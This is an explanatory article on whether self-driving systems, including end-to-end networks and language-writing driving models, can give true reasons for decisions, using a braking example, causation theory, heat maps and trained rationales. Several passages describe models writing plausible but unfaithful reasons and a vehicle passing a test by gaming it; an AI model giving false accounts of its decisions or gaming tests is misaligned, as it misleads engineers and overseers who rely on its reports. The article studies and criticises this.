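# Requiring self-driving systems to explain their decisions

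## What does it mean to ask a self-driving system for its reasons?

A self-driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a car in place of a person. Engineers used to write much of the driving behaviour as rules. Increasingly, they instead train a neural network on recorded driving and simulation. The trained network, called a learned driving policy, maps what the car senses to what it does, and it can brake at the right moment without anyone having written down why. Researchers have responded by studying explanations for self-driving cars. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 survey of that work by Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, defines an explanation broadly as information that presents a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome in an intelligible way. This definition does not specify whether the reason has to be true of the system.

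Suppose a self-driving car is travelling along a city street at 40 km/h towards a crossing with a traffic light. A pedestrian is waiting at the kerb. Within about a second, the car ahead shows its brake lights, the light turns amber, and the self-driving car brakes. Someone asks why. Any one of these three things would have been reason enough for a human driver to slow down. Nobody can tell from the braking alone which of them made the car brake, or whether the cause was something else, such as a shadow on the road.

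### From camera image to brake

A modular system divides the work among separate programs. Perception finds the pedestrian, the car ahead and the colour of the light in the sensor data. Prediction estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds. The planner then chooses the car's path and speed and outputs them as a trajectory, a series of future positions with times. Control turns the trajectory into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), a survey, still described the state of the art as an assembly of many separate models for tasks such as detecting signs and cars, marking out lanes and tracking traffic.

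Each hand-over between programs can leave a record that a person can read. After the braking case, an engineer might find in the log that the planner had capped the speed to keep a minimum gap to the car ahead, and that the pedestrian, standing still, had imposed no limit. But the perception program is usually a neural network too, and the log will not show why it labelled a patch of pixels "pedestrian".

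An end-to-end system has no hand-overs between stages. Engineers train one network as a whole to go from sensor data to a trajectory or, in early versions, straight to a steering command. The chip maker NVIDIA built the early example that drew most attention. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a network of nine layers and about 250,000 adjustable parameters that took the image from one front camera and put out a single number, the inverse of the turning radius. Bojarski and colleagues wanted to avoid recognising features that people had picked out in advance, such as lane markings or other cars, and writing "if, then, else" rules based on them. They argued that engineers choose such intermediate stages partly because people can interpret them, which does not guarantee the best driving. On an unpaved road, the network's first layers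 responded to the outline of the road, though nobody had trained them to find it. But Bojarski and colleagues could not separate the part of the network that perceived from the part that controlled.

A driving VLA (vision-language-action model) adds words. It takes in camera images and produces both a trajectory and a text about the scene and the decision, its stated reasoning. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) follows a fixed order: first the recent camera images and the car's own recent motion, then the text, then a trajectory for roughly the next six seconds. Write o for the images and motion, R for the text and a for the accelerations and curvatures that make up the trajectory. When the model learns from examples, training raises the probability

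p(R, a | o) = p(R | o) · p(a | o, R).

The last factor affects whether we can read R as the reason for a. The trajectory can depend on the text, but it can also depend directly on the images, and the formula doesn't specify how much weight each gets. In the braking case, the model could write that it is slowing for the pedestrian when it is slowing only because of the brake lights in the picture. Only experiments can show how often that happens.

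### How a policy learns without reasons

In imitation learning, engineers record people driving and adjust the network until its output matches what the person did. Bojarski and colleagues collected about 72 hours of driving and minimised the mean squared difference between the network's steering command and the human's. They also added shifted and rotated images, with the steering corrected to match, because a network trained only on good driving does not learn to recover from its own errors.

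Their network only steered. For braking, a better example is the controller that Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, trained on dashcam video. Apart from a term that kept its attention on few regions of the image, the training penalised, at each moment t,

(aₜ − âₜ)² + (cₜ − ĉₜ)²,

where a is the acceleration of the human-driven car, c its change of course, and the hats mark the network's predictions. Imagine a hundred recordings that resemble the braking case. They hold a hundred decelerations. They do not hold whether the driver slowed for the pedestrian, the car or the light. If the three usually occur together, a network that responds to only one of them can match the drivers nearly as well as a network that responds to all three.

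Reinforcement learning replaces the human example with a score. The policy acts, usually in simulation, and a reward function adds points for things such as progress and subtracts them for things such as collisions or leaving the road. Training then makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. People write the reward function, so it records some of their purposes. A penalty for collisions shows why they wanted a car that brakes, but it does not identify what made the car brake on a particular occasion.

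Driving VLAs are trained on data that include written reasons, but those reasons explain somebody else's driving. For *Alpamayo-R1*, human annotators and, for most of the data, language models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 reviewed recorded clips and wrote down why the car had done what it did. The rules are sensible. The reasons may cite only what was visible in the two seconds before the decision. The annotator picks at most one decision about speed from a fixed list, which has separate entries for following a lead vehicle, yielding to a pedestrian and stopping for a light. Under a checklist, the immediate cause takes priority, so a stopped car ahead is chosen over a red light when the car is not first in the queue. By those rules, the braking case would probably be labelled "slow down for the car ahead", whatever the driver's actual reason was.

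A model trained on such labels learns to write what a careful annotator would write. Reinforcement learning then rewards the quality of the text (as graded by another model), consistency between text and action, and the trajectory itself. The consistency reward penalizes a model that writes "stop" and drives on. It may not catch a model that writes "pedestrian" when it is actually braking in response to brake lights, since both reasons call for the same action.

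### Four meanings of "explain"

A description, such as "The car slowed from 40 to 10 km/h before the crossing," reports an action without its cause, and anyone with the speed log can check it. Kim and colleagues collected descriptions and reasons separately for BDD-X, a dataset of 6,984 driving videos with human commentary. Annotators typed what the driver was doing into one box and why into another, because separate boxes had helped them understand the task in early trials.

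A faithful explanation names what caused the system's action. If the system braked because of the brake lights ahead, then "it braked for the car in front" is faithful, but "it braked for the pedestrian" is not, even if it sounds better. A faithful explanation therefore implies claims about what the same system would have done in a different scene, and those claims can turn out to be false.

A post-hoc rationale comes from a process that did not make the decision. If a separate language model is given a video of the braking case and asked why the car slowed, it may well write, "The car slowed to let the pedestrian cross." That explanation is plausible, meaning most people would find it convincing, but the model had no access to the cause and could only be right by guessing from how cars generally behave. Kim and colleagues called such statements rationalizations and distinguished them from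 introspective explanations, which draw on the system's internal state. They acknowledged that the "ground truth" reasons in their own data were often rationalizations too, because the annotators, who were asked to imagine themselves as driving instructors, were watching someone else drive. A driving VLA can have the same problem even if it writes its text first. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey by NVIDIA researchers, warns that a text can look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action.

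A justification shows that the action was acceptable under traffic law or a safety standard, whatever caused it. Where the law requires drivers to stop on amber if they safely can, "The light was amber and the car had room to stop" justifies the braking, even if the light had no effect on the network. A faithful explanation can also reveal that an action had no justification, such as when the car braked hard because of a shadow.

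The answer "Because the car ahead was braking" could be a faithful explanation, a lucky guess or a defence of the action, and the wording alone is not enough to tell which. Rationale is the neutral word for any statement that someone offers as the reason for a driving action, true or not.

### Who asks, and what for

Omeiza and colleagues sort the people who want explanations into three groups: end users and the wider public; technical groups such as developers; and regulators, among whom they count insurers. All three want what they call explanations, but they need different things from them.

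A safety driver, who sits at the wheel to take over if the system fails, has a second or two to act. In that time, the driver needs to know whether the system has registered the pedestrian and what it is about to do, so a reason given after the car has stopped comes too late. A passenger has more time and less to do. A plausible rationale is enough if the only aim is to calm the passenger, but if it is false, it works against what Omeiza and colleagues call calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do.

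The engineer needs to know whether the car passed a test for the right reason. *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), a blog post on testing, raises the concern that a vehicle might pass through luck or by gaming the test. Suppose the braking case was a test of yielding to pedestrians, and the car passed because it braked for the car in front. It might not stop if the car in front weren't there. To find out, the engineer needs a faithful explanation or a second test without the lead car.

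A crash investigator also asks about cause, but about a single past event, and sometimes has nobody to interview. Omeiza and colleagues retell an example from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, as the Molly problem. An empty self-driving car hits a girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone, and there are no eyewitnesses. The investigator would want to know what the vehicle detected and which road rules and signs it acted on.

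A regulator cares less about one braking manoeuvre than about the thousands that the same software will perform in other cars, so a reason is useful to it mainly as evidence of how the software will behave in future. A court has to decide who is responsible for a harm. That depends largely on whether the system's action was justified, but if someone claims the software was defective, the court may also need to know what caused the action.

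### How the demand arose

NVIDIA's test car set off much of the public argument. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia demonstrates self-driving car that learned entirely from watching humans* (2016) reported that the company had released a video that September of a car for which it had programmed no explicit object detection, mapping, path planning or control. In Quartz's *Nvidia taught a self-driving car to drive like a human*, a spokesperson described the video as research and said the company had no plans yet to develop this particular technology for the road. The following April, the journalist Will Knight argued in *MIT Technology Review* that if such a car one day hit a tree or sat at a green light, even its engineers might struggle to find out why, and "you can't ask it".

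In *Validating AI driven systems*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Chambers (2017) quoted Knight at length and challenged the profession to validate "explainability". The replies contain much of the later dispute. Ladkin (2017), writing under the same subject line, held that when a self-driving car misbehaves, perhaps only the manufacturer has to discover why, because a licensing authority can just withdraw the licence. Thomas (2017) doubted that it would be politically possible for any authority to take a fleet off the road permanently over one accident, or even a few dozen, if the cars had fewer accidents per mile than human drivers. He also questioned whether anyone needed the truth. He suggested that "an acceptable story (true or false) after the event" might be enough, since there is some evidence that human brains produce their explanations in the same way.

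The comparison with people works tolerably well for a passenger who wants reassurance, but badly for an engineer, because a false explanation of a software fault leads to the wrong repair in every car that runs the software. Ladkin agreed that the exact mechanism was secondary, but said a good explanation of a decision should also explain why the alternatives were rejected. "There was a pedestrian," for example, does not explain why the car braked instead of easing off slightly and carrying on.

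NVIDIA's own engineers took up the question the same month in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017), which dealt with a steering network they now called PilotNet. Systems that write text became common later. Tang and colleagues reviewed 130 methods that put intermediate reasoning, most often in language, between observation and driving decision, and found that growth sped up after 2025. When NVIDIA launched its Alpamayo models in January 2026, chief executive Jensen Huang promised cars that could "explain their driving decisions", according to IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026). At that point the company offered them as teacher models, from which developers would derive smaller ones to run in the car. In September, *Motional and MIT AI explains self-driving car decisions* (Daws,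 2026) reported on a system from the self-driving company Motional and MIT that gives explanations in real time.

Two months later, NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) described Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model designed to run on the car's own computer. It has two billion parameters and takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to get from camera image to trajectory. To save computation, it generates text only when needed and generates less of it in routine driving. If the stop at the crossing counts as routine, the model may brake without writing anything, and anyone who asks why will have to find the reason some other way.

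## What would make an explanation of a learned driving decision true?

"It braked because of the pedestrian" implies that the car would not have braked if the pedestrian had been absent and everything else had been the same. This is the counterfactual theory of causation, which Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, describe as prominent in philosophy and psychology. Lawyers call this the but-for test. According to *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), it may be the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, where someone claims compensation for an injury.

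An explanation of a driving decision is a claim about the cause of a single event. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) distinguishes such "actual" causes from general ones, such as smoking as a cause of lung cancer. A network that generally brakes for pedestrians may have braked for something else in a particular case, so a good record with pedestrians does not make the explanation "it braked for a pedestrian" true.

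### Active, dormant and distractor objects

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, a set of test questions about causes in recorded street scenes, turn the but-for test into definitions. Let S be the car's speed, acceleration and change of heading at the moment of interest, and G the scene over the two seconds before it. An object X is active if deleting it from those two seconds would change S:

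active(X) ⇔ S(G) ≠ S(G without X).

An object is dormant if it makes no difference now but could do so after one realistic move of its own within half a second. Write R(X) for the states it could reach in that time:

dormant(X) ⇔ not active(X), and active(X → x′) for some x′ in R(X).

Any other visible object is a distractor:

distractor(X) ⇔ not active(X) and not dormant(X).

Chembu and colleagues define "realistic" narrowly. They count a pedestrian at the kerb as dormant if the person is facing the road and moving forward, but not if the person is standing still and facing away. They also exclude the possibility that a parked car's door might open, because otherwise nearly everything in view would count as dormant.

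Their labels describe the human who drove during the recording. An explanation of a network has to use the network's own output as S, which can change the labels. Suppose the network in the braking case responds only to brake lights ahead. The car ahead is active, because without it the network would hold its speed. A pedestrian about to step off the kerb would be dormant for a human driver but is a distractor for this network, which would not brake even if the pedestrian walked into the road.

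The amber light is harder to classify. If the car ahead is braking for the light, then a green light would have let that car continue, and ours would not have braked. Chembu and colleagues include knock-on effects like this and hold fixed everything that does not depend on the changed object, so the light is active by their rule. But if an engineer recolours only the light in the image and leaves the car ahead braking, the network still brakes. Both results are correct, because the light led to the braking even though the network does not respond to traffic lights. "All else equal" could describe either test, so whoever runs one has to specify which.

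Timing also matters, because a green light that the car has just passed no longer affects what it does, even though it was the reason the car entered the junction. Chembu and colleagues call such an object triggering. They call an object sustaining if deleting it at the last instant would still change the behaviour. An investigator who edits only the final frame would miss every triggering cause.

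A deletion test also needs a control. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) masked parts of accident videos just before the collision and counted how often a model changed its choice between stopping, slowing and keeping speed. One three-billion-parameter model changed its choice in 45.7% of cases when they masked the object that caused the accident, 45.7% when they masked an irrelevant object, and 45.8% when they masked background. Most of the other models were about as unselective, whereas people changed their decisions mainly when the causal object was missing. These were fairly small general models that Oh and Lee had fine-tuned, so the numbers may not carry over to a production system. But the control is still needed there, because a car that stops braking when the pedestrian is masked might also stop braking when an irrelevant object, such as a litter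 bin, is masked.

### When either cause would have been enough

In a variant of the braking case, there is no car ahead, the pedestrian steps out just as the light turns amber, and the network would brake for either. Removing the pedestrian or turning the light green would not alone prevent the braking, so by the but-for test, neither caused it. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

Halpern treats the same structure as a forest fire, in which an arsonist drops a match, lightning strikes, and either would have burned the forest down. Write B for braking, P for the pedestrian stepping out and L for the amber light, each 1 if it happens and 0 if not:

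B = max(P, L).

The original definition by Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl makes P a cause, because it lets us imagine the light as green, and under a green light the pedestrian makes the difference. Halpern's modified definition no longer allows us to invent a different light. A set of facts is a cause if three conditions hold:

- The facts and the effect all occurred.
- Changing the facts in the set would have prevented the effect, where we may hold other things fixed, but only as they actually were.
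- No smaller set would do. (Otherwise dropping a cigarette and sneezing would be a cause of the fire.)

By this definition, the cause of the braking is the pedestrian and the light together, and the pedestrian alone is only part of it. "It braked for the pedestrian" is therefore incomplete. The full explanation is that the car braked for both, and either would have been enough.

The modified definition suits driving because it separates this network from a much worse one. Suppose a second network brakes only when both the pedestrian and the red light are present, so that B = min(P, L). Without either one it would drive on, so each passes the but-for test, and "it braked because of the pedestrian" is true. Yet this second network would not brake for a pedestrian who stepped out on a green light. The first network would, but when both are present neither passes the but-for test, because either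 alone is enough to make it brake.

A backup system causes a related problem. Suppose the planner slows for the car ahead, but if it had done nothing, a separate emergency brake would have stopped for the pedestrian a moment later. The vehicle would have braked even without the car ahead, so the car ahead again fails the but-for test. This is called preemption, where two routes could each have produced the outcome but only one operated. Halpern's solution is to hold fixed what actually happened along the way, which here includes the fact that the emergency brake did not fire. If that fact is kept and the car ahead is removed, the vehicle drives on, so the car ahead is the cause.

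That argument depends on a log entry showing that the emergency brake stayed idle. Halpern points out that a model containing only the possible causes and the outcome has the same form as the model of the forest fire, so it can't be used to tell the two cases apart. An engineer who tests an end-to-end system only from outside has much the same problem.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of a cause either. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, complains that the exact meanings of "preemption" and "overdetermination" remain elusive. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists several later refinements, including one in which a cause is a necessary member of a set of conditions that together suffice. The pedestrian would be a cause after all by that definition. Halpern knows of no way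 to show that a definition is right, only that it is useful. Anyone who requires "the cause" of a braking decision should therefore specify the definition beforehand and expect more testing, since ten objects allow ten single deletions, 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations in all.

### What should matter and what does

A building at the roadside should have no effect on braking, but it can have one. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, a method for auditing trained planners, measure the two things separately. To find what moves the planner, they delete one detected object i and measure how far the planned path shifts:

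rᵢ = ‖f(Q, e) − f(Q without i, e)‖,

where f is the planner, Q the set of detected objects and e the car's own state. To find what could matter, they compute a score from the geometry of the scene: whether the object is in the car's path, how soon the two would collide, and what sort of object it is. If r is large and the score is near zero, the object is moving the plan for no physical reason.

In an audit of SparseDrive, a public end-to-end planner, on 81 frames of recorded driving, objects that could physically matter moved the plan 9.5 times as much on average as objects that could not. In some frames, however, the most influential irrelevant object moved the plan as much as a relevant one did. Although the average is encouraging about the planner, an explanation of a decision has to be correct for the particular frame.

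Geometric measures such as time to collision capture only some of what should affect a driving decision. A traffic light beside the road has no time to collision, but it is a reason to stop because the law makes it one. An explanation that cites only things that ought to cause braking is a justification, and it is false if the network braked because of something else, such as a building.

### Braking because the brake light is on

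Imitation learning can easily produce such networks. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates why with two imaginary networks that learn from the same recorded driving. The first gets an image of the view through the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second gets the same image with the dashboard masked. The first network can match the recorded driver by braking whenever the light is on. It does well on recordings held back for testing but fails on the road, because the light comes on only after the car has started to brake, and nothing prompts the network to start braking. The second network has less information, but it learns to respond to pedestrians and drives well.

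De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, and most driving researchers call it causal confusion. At each moment, only some of what is visible causes the expert's action. De Haan and colleagues call the rest nuisance variables. A nuisance variable can still predict the action very well, because the previous action influences both what is visible now and what the expert does next. Once the network is driving, its own actions determine what it sees, and that correlation can disappear.

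The dashboard is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, they printed the player's previous move on the screen as a small number. A network given the number predicted the expert's moves better on held-out data but played worse. For driving, they cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that received the car's recent path had a lower prediction error on recorded data than one that did not (0.834 against 0.989). When it drove, it needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38), though the collision figures had a wide spread.

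Newer planners have a version of the same fault. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes it to networks that take in the car's own speed and motion too early, which lets the planner bypass the scene. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that removing the perception input altogether barely changes the usual scores on recorded driving. So a planner can score well when the true answer to "why is it braking?" is "because it was already braking". "Because of the pedestrian" sounds more sensible but is false. An engineer needs the true answer, however absurd it sounds, to predict that the car will not begin to brake for the next pedestrian.

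Recordings alone may never reveal that the network brakes in response to the dashboard light, because in them the light and the braking always occur together. Finding this out requires switching the light on or off by itself. De Haan and colleagues propose this test to learn what the expert responds to, and a human driver's braking stays the same. Running the test on the network would show that its braking changes with the light.

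### When the reason is a text

In a vision-language-action model that drives, the stated reasoning may itself influence the trajectory. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which only has to improve the driving. Writing out its reasoning can improve a model's driving even when the text misdescribes the decision. The strictest kind of faithfulness requires the text to be a mediator, with the scene affecting the trajectory only through the text.

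They divide the text R into stages. R₁ describes the scene, R₂ justifies a move, and R₃ names the manoeuvre, for example "lane keeping" or "turn right". Suppose someone overwrites stage k with different words, r′, and leaves the images o as they were. Writing do(…) for a value set by hand, the condition is

p(a | do(Rₖ = r′), o, earlier stages) = E[ p(a | R₃) ],

where the average E runs over whatever the model would go on to write after r′. If the overwritten stage is R₃ itself, nothing follows it and the right-hand side is just p(a | r′). The images appear on the left of the equation and are missing on the right, so after the overwrite they must make no difference to the action. If an engineer replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car has to turn right. If it stays in its lane because the images still show a straight road, the text was not carrying the decision.

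A model like *Alpamayo-R1*, which also has a direct route from images to trajectory, can meet the condition only if training has left that route unused.

Taken literally, the condition is probably too strict for driving. "Slow down for the car ahead" does not include the distance to the car's bumper, so no planner could stop in the right place from those words alone. Foutter and colleagues assume that each stage contains everything relevant from the stages before it, and they acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. In a weaker version, the words would determine the manoeuvre and the images would supply the measurements. Overwriting the words would still test the explanation, since "turn right" would have to produce some right turn.

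A text can influence the decision and still give a false reason for it. A model might write "pedestrian ahead" whenever brake lights appear in its images, then brake because of what it wrote. The text is a mediator, because the model drives on if the text is overwritten. But if the pedestrian is deleted from the images, the model still writes "pedestrian ahead" and brakes. "It braked because of the pedestrian" is true only if the pedestrian caused the text and the text caused the braking. Foutter and colleagues apply the same standard to a car that changes lanes around a fallen tree. If the tree is removed, the car should continue straight.

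Because overwriting is laborious, they also define an easier check of whether the description fits the images, the justification fits the description, and the trajectory fits what the model wrote. They show that a text meeting the strict condition would always pass this check if consistency were judged perfectly. But a text can pass without meeting the strict condition, because a model can write a consistent text and compute its trajectory without using it.

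### Choosing among true explanations

Most decisions have more than one true explanation, and the right one depends on which alternative the person asking has in mind. The pedestrian may explain why the car braked instead of holding its speed, but a van in the next lane may better explain why it braked instead of swerving. A contrastive explanation names what made the difference between the action and a stated alternative. A tester can check the van explanation by deleting the van from the scene and seeing whether the car swerves. If no driver in the training recordings ever swerved, perhaps no change to the scene would make this network swerve, and then the van would not explain why the car braked instead of swerving.

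A contrastive explanation can also imply a purpose that the system never had. Gyevnar and colleagues compare two sentences about a car that stops for people crossing. "If the pedestrians were not crossing the road, the car would not have stopped" changes the cause. "If the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians" changes the action and so implies what the stop was for. People in their study rated explanations by purpose above counterfactual ones. But Gyevnar and colleagues note that an explanation by purpose implies that the car computed that not stopping would be worse. A planner that scores several trajectories and picks the best may have done this, whereas a network trained by imitation could have stopped without comparing any alternatives.

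Which explanation is true can depend on how precisely the outcome is described. In Halpern's forest example, the lightning is only part of a cause of there being a fire, but it is a cause in its own right if the model also includes the fire's intensity. Similarly, a network might brake harder for a pedestrian and an amber light together than for either alone. The pedestrian then caused the car to brake that hard, but didn't cause it to brake, because it would have braked for the light anyway. How the explanation names the object also matters. If the network would have braked just as hard for a litter bin in the same place, "pedestrian" is too specific, and a safety engineer would want to know that.

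Some causes lie further back, in the training data. Guo and colleagues describe a planner that slows near a particular building because the drivers in its training logs often slowed there. The explanation "because of the building" is true of the network but does not help anyone repair it. The explanation "because the logs contain so many slowdowns at that spot" does help, and it implies the counterfactual that the network would not slow there if it had been trained without those slowdowns. Testing that requires retraining the network, which takes far more work than deleting a building from an image. Retraining is also one of the remedies. In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a planner with an added module meant to remove such false associations.

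An explanation also has to be short enough to take in, and shortening it can make it false. The SparseDrive audit covered about 50 detected objects per frame. Deleting any one of them might shift the plan by a few centimetres, but a list of all 50 would be useless to a passenger, even though it would be accurate. Someone therefore has to decide which changes count. Chembu and colleagues count a change only if it amounts to a different driving action, such as stopping or yielding. This is a sensible cut-off, but another would give a different list of causes.

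Overdetermined decisions are awkward to explain even when there are only two causes. The annotators for *Alpamayo-R1* could pick at most one decision about speed, so when a pedestrian and an amber light would each have stopped the car, their label had to leave one out. "It braked for the pedestrian" is brief, but it suggests that the car would otherwise have driven on. "The pedestrian alone would have been enough" is nearly as brief, and it is true. That would probably satisfy a passenger, but an engineer checking how the car responds to amber lights would also need to know that the light alone would have stopped it.

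## Can reasons be recovered from the network after it has acted?

After an incident like the braking case, an engineer usually has the recorded camera images and a copy of the network. The engineer can rerun the network on the same images or on altered ones and read every number inside it, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent. Researchers have tried several ways of inferring a reason from them without changing how the network drives.

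### Heat maps

A heat map colours the camera image according to how much each part supposedly mattered. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, computed one for PilotNet, NVIDIA's steering network. Its five convolutional layers pick out visual patterns, and each layer holds grids of numbers, called feature maps, that are high where a pattern occurs. Bojarski and colleagues averaged the feature maps in each layer l into one grid, Āₗ. They then started at the top layer and worked down, each time enlarging the result to the size of the grid below and multiplying the two:

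M₅ = Ā₅, and Mₗ = Āₗ × enlarge(Mₗ₊₁) for l = 4, 3, 2, 1.

The heat map is M₁ enlarged to the size of the image. A spot is bright only if the network was active there at every level.

The results looked sensible. The map highlighted lane lines and the bases of cars but not a crosswalk line running across the road. On roads without markings, it highlighted parked cars or the grass at the edge. It also highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle of a kind that, as far as the engineers knew, was not in the training images.

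However, the formula uses only the convolutional layers. PilotNet has three more layers after them, which combine the features into a steering command and could give a bright feature no weight. If a network of this design also controlled the brakes, its map for the braking case would probably show the pedestrian, the car ahead and the light all bright, and the map would be the same even if the last three layers gave the pedestrian no weight.

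Bojarski and colleagues tested whether the bright regions of their map controlled the steering. In 200 images, they moved the bright regions and a 30-pixel margin around them sideways, and left the rest in place. The steering command changed almost as much as when they moved the whole image, and much less when they moved only the background. This is good evidence that the bright regions together controlled the steering. But the test doesn't separate the effects of objects within those regions, so a lane line could account for the whole effect even if a pedestrian in the same region contributed nothing.

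### Attention, with the useless parts removed

*Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) tested bright regions one at a time. Its network included an attention stage that gave each of 200 cells in the image a weight and multiplied the cell's features by that weight. The weights added up to 1. Because the steering command depended on the weighted features, a cell with a weight near zero could barely affect it. Adding this stage had little effect on accuracy. On one test set, the average steering error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees with attention and 2.54 without.

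A high weight shows only that a cell could have mattered. Kim and Canny give the example of trees and bushes where road signs often stand. The network has to pass those areas on for closer inspection, even if there turns out to be no sign. They therefore grouped the high-weight areas into blobs, blacked out each blob in the image and ran the network again. On two sets of recorded driving, 62% and 58% of the blobs had no real effect. Kim and Canny deleted these from the map, where they would have appeared as false reasons for what the network did.

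This is a simple version of the but-for test, and it has the same weakness with overdetermined decisions: if a pedestrian and an amber light would each have stopped the car, the filter deletes both. The measurement has another problem as Kim and Canny describe it, because they looked for a drop in accuracy compared with the human driver. If a shadow made the network steer wrongly, blacking out the shadow would improve accuracy, and a filter that keeps only regions whose removal lowers accuracy would discard the true cause. An engineer investigating a fault should measure any change in the output.

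Their networks only steered, mostly on motorways in daylight, and their data excluded frames in which the car had stopped. Attention maps are also not always readable. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) reports that adding ordinary attention to a driving network called ChauffeurNet produced "vague and verbose" maps that did not make the network easier to interpret.

### Do the maps depend on the network at all?

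A heat map can look right because it outlines the objects in the picture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output, and redrawing the heat map each time. Random weights destroy what a classifier has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change.

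The simplest maps show the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. These changed as expected when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's layers. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during the calculation and produces cleaner images, hardly changed however many layers were randomised. Maps from other methods could mislead a viewer because they still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomised, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. An edge detector, which uses no training and no network, produced images very similar to some of the maps.

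Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as though the network had based its answer on the digit's shape.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the test images may have made the maps similar. If an image contains one centred object, even a random network may respond mainly to that object, so its map can match the trained network's and both can be correct. They built images from two photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the right answer. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both halves for a random one. They concluded that the test may be too easy to pass to tell good methods from bad ones, not that Guided Backpropagation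 is sound.

A street scene has many objects, so it is closer to the espresso and baboon images than to an image of a lone bird. That should make the test fairer for driving networks, and the test takes little compute. Randomising the last three layers of PilotNet would leave its map unchanged, because the map's formula doesn't use them.

A map that passed would still not explain the braking. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, but "because of the pedestrian" is a claim about what would have happened without the pedestrian. If the network is already braking as hard as it ever does in such a scene, tiny changes may have no effect even though removing the pedestrian would change the braking.

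### Sentences learned from onlookers

The reader of a heat map has to work out what a bright patch means. Kim and colleagues wanted the system to give a reason in words, such as "because the light is red", and they collected the BDD-X commentaries to train it. These cover over 26,000 actions in 77 hours of video. The workers who wrote them had to know US driving rules and pass a qualification test.

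Kim and colleagues trained the driving network first and then froze it, so nothing they did afterwards could alter the driving. A second network, the explanation generator, received the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course along with features from the images, and learned to write the annotators' sentences. What varied was the generator's link to the controller:

- With strong alignment, the generator used the controller's own attention map, so it could draw only on image regions that the controller had weighted.
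- With weak alignment, it had its own map but paid a penalty for departing from the controller's.
- For comparison, a third version had its own map and no penalty. Kim and colleagues called its output rationalization.

The penalty in the weakly aligned version was

λ Σ αᶜ (log αᶜ − log αʲ),

where αᶜ is the controller's weight on a region, αʲ the generator's weight on the same region, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. It is zero when the two maps are identical.

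Alignment changed what the generator wrote. In one example, the controller's attention was on a vehicle in front. The aligned versions wrote that the car in front was moving slowly, while the unaligned one missed that vehicle and wrote that the car was turning right. The reasons were also scored on CIDEr, which measures how closely a sentence matches the wording of a human one. The best weakly aligned version scored 69.5, the best strongly aligned version 66.1, and the unaligned version 62.0. Both of these aligned versions used a controller that Kim and colleagues had pushed towards narrower attention, which raised its average error in acceleration from 2.29 to 2.68 m/s².

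Human judges saw less of a difference. Across 250 video clips, at least two of three judges accepted 66.0% of the reasons from the weakly aligned version, 64.0% from the unaligned one and 62.4% from the strongly aligned one. The gap between the top two is five clips, which could easily be chance. Still, the version most tightly linked to the controller came last, which is awkward. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller also attends to places where, for example, a stop sign could have been, and that this may confuse the generator.

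All of these scores measure agreement with an annotator who watched a human driver and guessed at the driver's reasons. Training rewards the generator for reproducing the annotator's words, regardless of what caused the controller to act. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot provide a real ground truth, which would be an account of the controller's own reasons. They describe the benefit of alignment as greater plausibility to humans.

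In the braking case, this scoring can reward the wrong answer. Suppose the controller responds only to brake lights, but most annotators of similar clips wrote "because a pedestrian is waiting to cross". A generator that produces the same false explanation would score higher than one that produces the true explanation, "because the car ahead is braking". Alignment might help if the controller's attention were confined to the car ahead. But Kim and Canny had found that attention often covers things that have no effect, and Kim and colleagues left filtering out such regions to future work.

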